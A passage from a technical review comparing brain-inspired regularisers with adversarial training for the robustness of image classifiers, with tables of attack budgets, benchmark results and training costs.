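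The link is also much weaker in a broader comparison. Hoak and colleagues used AutoAttack, at budgets up to 1/255, on 118 networks from Brain-Score, a public platform that rates networks on their similarity to neural recordings and human behaviour. The average score on the neural benchmarks explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy (a correlation of about 0.36). The average score on the behavioural benchmarks explained 7% at the smallest budget and no significant amount at the larger ones.

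A few of the 106 benchmarks did track robustness closely, which an average can hide. Two of them measure how well a network predicts V1 and V2 responses to texture patterns, and several others measure whether it relies on shape when shape and texture conflict. Many of the behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness at the larger perturbation budgets. Some high correlations will occur by chance among 106 benchmarks, but the V1 result agrees with the earlier studies. Hoak and colleagues used budgets far below the usual 4/255 for ImageNet to distinguish networks that would otherwise all have scored zero.

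### Likeness to V4 and IT

Results differ for later brain areas. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) measured whether the same pictures are easy or hard to classify for two observers, each a brain or a network. For each observer, the paper found the straight line through the responses along which two categories, such as cars and planes, are best separated, and recorded each picture's position on it. A picture near the middle is hard for that observer to classify. The paper then correlated the pictures' positions between the two observers, separately for each category.

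Noisy recordings lower such a correlation, so they split each observer's neurons or units into halves and divided:

$$\rho = \frac{r_{\text{cross}}}{r_{\text{self}}}$$

Here r_cross is the typical correlation between half of one observer's data and half of the other's, and r_self is the typical correlation between two halves of the same observer's data. If r_cross is 0.2 and r_self is 0.5, the corrected value is 0.4.

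The brain data were responses of 100 V4 and IT neurons in each of two monkeys to 3,200 pictures of objects in eight categories.

| Comparison | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 ordinary ImageNet networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 adversarially trained networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| Adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

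Adversarial training made networks much more similar to each other but did not make them more similar to the monkeys. Among the ordinary networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were less similar to the monkeys (correlation −0.70). The study used only two monkeys, and Qian and colleagues caution that the objects may not have meant much to the animals.

The conflict with the V1 result may come from the difference in brain area, but the measures also differ. Kong and colleagues used regression to find the combination of units that best predicts each neuron, so a network can score well even if it uses those units for something else. Qian and colleagues looked only at the direction that matters for telling two categories apart. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, a 2024 study, scored networks on how well they predict neurons, as the V1 study did, and also found an advantage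 for robust networks. Of its measures of how well networks cope with unfamiliar images, only adversarial robustness was correlated with better predictions of neural responses to naturalistic pictures.

Networks that predict neural responses about equally well can also differ greatly in other ways. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* found that an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 predicted IT responses to natural pictures almost equally well. The researchers then used each network to design pictures that should drive a neuron to a chosen level, and showed them to the same monkey the next day. The robust network's pictures controlled the neurons precisely, while the ordinary network's pictures were much less successful. According to *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, networks that fail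 at this tend to produce fine, high-frequency patterns that have little effect on neurons. A high score for predicting IT is therefore weak evidence that a network responds to small changes as IT does, which is what a robustness regulariser needs to copy.

Equally robust networks can also differ in how human-like they are. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather and colleagues made artificial pictures that produce the same activity in a network as a natural picture does, and asked people to recognise them. Their networks included an AlexNet with VOneNet's V1 front end and another AlexNet that filters out fine detail before shrinking its feature maps. The two were about equally robust to adversarial perturbations, but people recognised the second network's pictures much more often.

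### Robust classifiers and human categories

The latest test asks whether robust classifiers put the boundaries between categories where people do. Reznik and colleagues took four ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, all adversarially trained at 4/255. For each pair, they searched for pictures that one network would confidently label, say, "lion" and the other "race car". The search adjusted the input of an image generator, which kept the results looking like objects, and minimised

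$$-\log f_1(A \mid x) - \log f_2(B \mid x)$$

where f₁ and f₂ are the two networks' probabilities for their assigned classes A and B. The loss is near zero only if both networks are sure of their different answers. This gave 1,008 controversial pictures, and 60 people chose between the two labels with no time limit, ten people per picture.

| Predictor of a person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
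| Each of the four networks, on pictures made to target it | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same networks, on pictures made with other pairs | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other adversarially trained networks | 60.7–73.2% |
| Majority of the other people, on the pictures targeting each network | 85.0–86.8% |

Each network did no better than chance (50%) on the pictures that targeted it. These pictures did not confuse people. Even where all ten people gave the same answer, the networks agreed with them only 45% to 55% of the time.

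The chance-level result is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems, because each answer a person gives matches exactly one of the two targeted networks, so the four scores must average about 50%. A single network could still have scored far above the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people who shared one network's boundaries, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The real scores show that none of the four was noticeably closer to people than the others, but they don't measure how far all four are from people in general.

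The 17 other networks are a fairer measure, since nobody had designed the pictures to fool them. They agreed with individual people on 67.3% of pictures on average, while two people agreed with each other on 81.3%. Among these networks, accuracy under PGD was not significantly related to agreement with people, although 17 networks are too few to detect a modest relation. The pictures came from disagreements between robust networks, so they probably concentrate on cases that such networks in general find difficult.

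The comparison included no ordinary networks, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training brings a network closer to people or takes it further away. Earlier work that Reznik and colleagues cite, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, found that people tended to side with the robust network when a robust and an ordinary one disagreed. Both findings can be true, because adversarial training only requires a network to keep its answer within a small distance of each training picture. It doesn't constrain the network's answers to pictures further away, such as the generator's odd lions and race cars. It would be interesting to run the same test on a network trained on IT or fMRI data, since its training signal covers the similarities between quite different pictures.

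## The cases side by side, and against adversarial training

Researchers have tested brain-inspired networks with attacks of very different strengths and reported the gains in different units. The table gives attack budgets in grey levels out of 255, in the L∞ norm unless marked. "Minimal" means the researchers set no budget and measured the smallest perturbation that fooled the network.

| Source of the target or design | Network and pictures | Strongest attack | Budget | Size of gain | Controls or comparisons | Adapted? |
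|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse V1 similarities, 2019 tests | ResNet-18, grey CIFAR-10 | Untargeted PGD | Minimal | Median 0.64 → 0.87 | Shuffled similarities, VGG features | No |
| Mouse V1 similarities, 2023 tests | ResNet-18, grey CIFAR-10 | Targeted boundary attack | Minimal | Median 1.25 → 2.89 | None | No |
| Pixel similarity, thresholded | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Boundary Attack, 50 steps | Minimal (L2) | About the same as the mouse target; none against SimBA | Mouse target, plain pixel similarity | No |
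| Monkey V1 responses | VGG-19, grey Tiny ImageNet | Targeted boundary attack | Minimal | Median 1.84 → 2.46 | None under attack | No |
| Monkey IT recordings | CORnet-S, ImageNet | PGD | 0.25 | Robustness rises with likeness to IT (correlation above 0.8) | Random and mismatched targets | No |
| Human fMRI, seven areas | ResNet-18, 50 ImageNet classes | AutoAttack | A range | All seven above every control | Random and shuffled targets, weight decay | No |
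| Fixed V1 model with noise (VOneNet) | ResNet-50, ImageNet | PGD averaged over the noise | 1 | 0.8% → 26.0% | Removal of each component | Yes |
| The same V1 model | Small network, CIFAR-10 | PGD averaged over the noise | 8 | 9.5% accuracy | Wavelets, random filters | Yes |
| Saturated units | Fully connected, digits | FGSM with repaired gradients | 64 | 96.6% falls to 1.7% | Ordinary network, 2.5% | Yes |
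| Multi-resolution ensemble | Ensemble, CIFAR-10 | Corrected adaptive attack | 8 | 62% falls to 11% | Published robust networks | Yes |

Every adapted attack in the table targeted a network with an unusual built-in feature, such as noise or saturated units. Under these attacks, the saturated network lost its whole gain in robustness, the ensemble lost most of its gain, and VOneNet kept most of its gain against perturbations of one grey level. Networks trained on brain data or pixel similarities lack such features, but nobody has tested them with an attack designed for them.

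The gains also tend to shrink as the attack gets harder. VOneNet is comparable to adversarial training against perturbations of one grey level, but close to chance at four. The pixel regulariser helps against a 50-step Boundary Attack but not against SimBA. The human fMRI networks are the main exception, since their ranking held under AutoAttack. However, their scores leave out any loss of clean accuracy.

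Some of the budgets are too far apart to compare. The monkey IT test allowed only a quarter of a grey level, and its larger pictures don't make up for that. Changing every value in a 224-by-224 colour picture by a quarter of a grey level gives an L2 length of 0.38, compared with 1.74 for 8 grey levels on a CIFAR-10 picture. The 64 grey levels in the saturated row are also fewer than the 77 or so (a budget of 0.3) that researchers routinely use to attack handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white and stay legible after changes that would ruin a photograph.

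### The same gain at different budgets

Even for a single network, the apparent gain depends on the budget. The minimal perturbations that Li and colleagues published in 2023 make it possible to estimate how much. The standard deviation was 0.52 times the mean for both the ordinary ResNet-18 and the mouse-regularised one. Suppose that the sizes follow a lognormal curve, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. An attack with budget ε then fails on a share of pictures equal to

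$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(\varepsilon/m)}{0.49}\right)$$

where m is the median minimal perturbation, Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and 0.49 follows from the ratio of 0.52. The estimates below use this spread for the 2019 medians as well.

| Network | Median | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, untargeted attack (2019) | 0.64 | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
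| Mouse-regularised, untargeted attack (2019) | 0.87 | 39% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary, targeted attack (2023) | 1.25 | 68% | 17% | 1% | 0% |
| Mouse-regularised, targeted attack (2023) | 2.89 | 98% | 77% | 25% | 2% |

Against the untargeted attack, training with the mouse target roughly doubles the share of images still classified correctly at a perturbation of one grey level, but adds almost nothing at two. Against the targeted attack, the gain peaks at about 60 percentage points at two grey levels and almost disappears at eight. Someone who chose the perturbation size after seeing these curves could report almost any gain between zero and 60 points.

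The figures are rough. They are calculated as if every picture were correctly classified before the attack, which is too generous. The reported means are also closer to the medians than they would be in a lognormal distribution, which suggests that fewer pictures need very large perturbations than the formula implies.

The last column shows why a mean minimal perturbation of about 3 grey levels gives so little protection at the standard budget of 8. An attacker with that budget can fool the network on every picture whose minimal perturbation is 8 or less. Only about one picture in fifty needs a larger change, which would be more than 2.6 times the mean. For an untargeted attack, with a median of 0.87, the formula leaves about three survivors in a million, which rounds to none of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures.

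### The distance to adversarial training

In 2019, Li and colleagues compared their regularised network with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The median minimal L∞ perturbation was 0.0034 (about 0.9 grey levels) for the regularised network and 0.029 (about 7.4 grey levels) for the adversarially trained one, which is 8.5 times as large. The ordinary network's median was 0.64 grey levels, so the regulariser's gain was about 3% of the difference between the ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

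If half the pictures need a change of more than 7.4 grey levels, slightly fewer than half should survive a budget of 8. This agrees with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured under twenty steps of PGD. The comparison isn't exact, because their network takes colour pictures and the regularised one takes grey pictures.

With the targeted attacks of 2023, the gap was smaller, but the seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks still had mean minimal perturbations five to six times as large as the mouse-regularised network's.

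### The best adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training has improved a lot since 2017. As of April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard was a WideResNet, a ResNet with many more filters per layer, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it first.

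MeanSparse, the runner-up on the leaderboard, has a higher AutoAttack score than the winner, 75.28% compared with 73.71%. It adds an operation to the winning network that suppresses small variations in the features. An adapted attack, which replaced the gradient of this operation with an approximation, cut its score to 73.10% and moved it below the winner.

| Pictures and L∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
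|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-B | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The CIFAR-100 result comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) and may be slightly too high for the same reason as MeanSparse's CIFAR-10 score. The ImageNet results come from Reznik and colleagues, who used a sample of 1,000 images, so each result has a standard error of about 1.5 points. ViT-B and Swin-L are transformers, and the other two are convolutional networks. The differences don't come from architecture alone, because the ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule and weaker data augmentation than the others. It also has 44.5 million parameters, compared with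 almost 200 million for each of the two largest networks.

The best ImageNet entry that Bunzel lists, a Swin-L with the MeanSparse operation, has almost the same robust accuracy, at 62.1%. The leaderboard had no network newer than 2024, so it may not include the latest methods.

### What this robustness costs

The leading CIFAR-10 network was trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as the 50,000 real images in the training set. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary step.

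They also estimated how far more computation could take the method. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality, and fitted the test loss under attack with

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow. E′ is the loss that no amount of either can remove, and both B′ and E′ depend on the quality of the synthetic pictures. Even with perfect synthetic pictures, the fit predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top graphics cards.

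People would not score 100% on this test either. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people pictures that AutoAttack had perturbed to fool their best network, and estimated that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked pictures. On that estimate, 73.7% should be judged against a ceiling of roughly 90%. The human test was small, but its result agrees with the limit from the scaling formula.

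The third drawback of adversarial training is lower accuracy on clean pictures. Bunzel compared 184 adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. At the L∞ budgets in the table above, the average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 it was 17.5 points. For about half of the networks, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact architecture and used that of a close relative. With exact matches only, the losses were 7.9, 8.5 and 14.0 points.

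The most robust networks lose less clean accuracy. The top ten on CIFAR-10 average 93.7% on clean pictures, about 5 points below the median of ordinary networks trained without extra data. Defending against an L2 budget of 0.5 also lowers clean accuracy less, by 3.5 points on average.

### What the regularisers offer

The regularisers need far less computation than adversarial training. Training a pixel-regularised ResNet-18 takes less than a thousandth of the operations used to train the leading CIFAR-10 network, judging by the training time that Attias and colleagues report, and even at the peak speed that Bartoldson and colleagues assume for a newer graphics card. Most of that difference comes from the size of the network and dataset, so computation per training step is a fairer comparison. It rises by a factor of 1.5 with the pixel regulariser, 2 with the mouse regulariser and about 9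 with adversarial training.

Their advantage in clean accuracy is less certain. For a network that scores 94%, the 90% rule that Attias and colleagues used to choose settings would allow a loss of about 9 points, more than the average loss from adversarial training. Attias and colleagues report slight losses, but the monkey V1 targets lowered clean accuracy by 3 points and VOneNet lowered it by 4.

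The regularisers also don't require choosing an attack in advance, whereas adversarial training prepares a network for one norm and one budget. Li and colleagues (2019) pointed out that adversarially trained networks often do poorly on other norms, sometimes worse than undefended ones. Their own network became more robust in L1, L2 and L∞ without training on any perturbations. But the evidence they cite for the weakness of adversarial training comes from handwritten digits, and the argument is less convincing on CIFAR-10. Brendel and colleagues (2019) measured a median L2 perturbation of 0.72 for a CIFAR-10 network trained against L∞ attacks, while the mouse-regularised network reached 0.13. Colour images have three values per pixel, which could account for a factor of up to about 1.7, but the adversarially trained network would still be about three times as robust in a norm it had not trained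 on.

The evidence for the regularisers is stronger on common corruptions, at least for large images. The networks regularised with mouse and monkey data were both more accurate than ordinary ones on corrupted images. In the 2023 comparison, adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but lowered it on corrupted ImageNet images. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to low clean accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the adversarially trained networks did better than the pixel-regularised one.

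Li and colleagues wanted to give networks brain-like features and expected benefits besides robustness, such as learning from fewer examples and adapting to new kinds of picture. They mention encouraging preliminary results on both but give no figures.

### Combining the two

Li and colleagues suggested in 2019 that adding the neural regulariser to adversarial training might give a stronger defence, but they didn't test it. Neither Attias and colleagues nor the human fMRI study combined the two methods. Guo and colleagues came closest when they retrained an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on recordings from monkey IT, but their goal was to predict neural responses, not to make a better classifier.

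The gain from combining the mouse target with adversarial training would depend on whether their effects add or multiply. The mouse target raised the median minimal perturbation by 0.23 grey levels, or 36%. If it added the same 0.23 grey levels to an adversarially trained network, the median would rise from 7.4 to about 7.6, and robust accuracy at 8/255 would barely change. If it added 36%, the median would reach about 10, and robust accuracy would be well over 50%.

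There are reasons to expect the smaller effect. Adversarially trained networks already rely more on coarse detail and predict V1 better than ordinary ones, so training them to match V1 may add little. Training them to match monkey IT could even make them less robust, because the IT sites were slightly less stable than the networks' own units.

The experiment would take little compute with pixel similarities. At the default setting, the pixel loss adds about 6% to the compute needed for adversarial training with ten attack steps. Judging by the 34 minutes that Attias and colleagues needed without adversarial training, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with the pixel loss would take about four hours on the same graphics card, and the same network without the pixel loss would take slightly less. Running AutoAttack at 8/255 on both networks would show whether the pixel loss adds any robustness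 beyond adversarial training alone.
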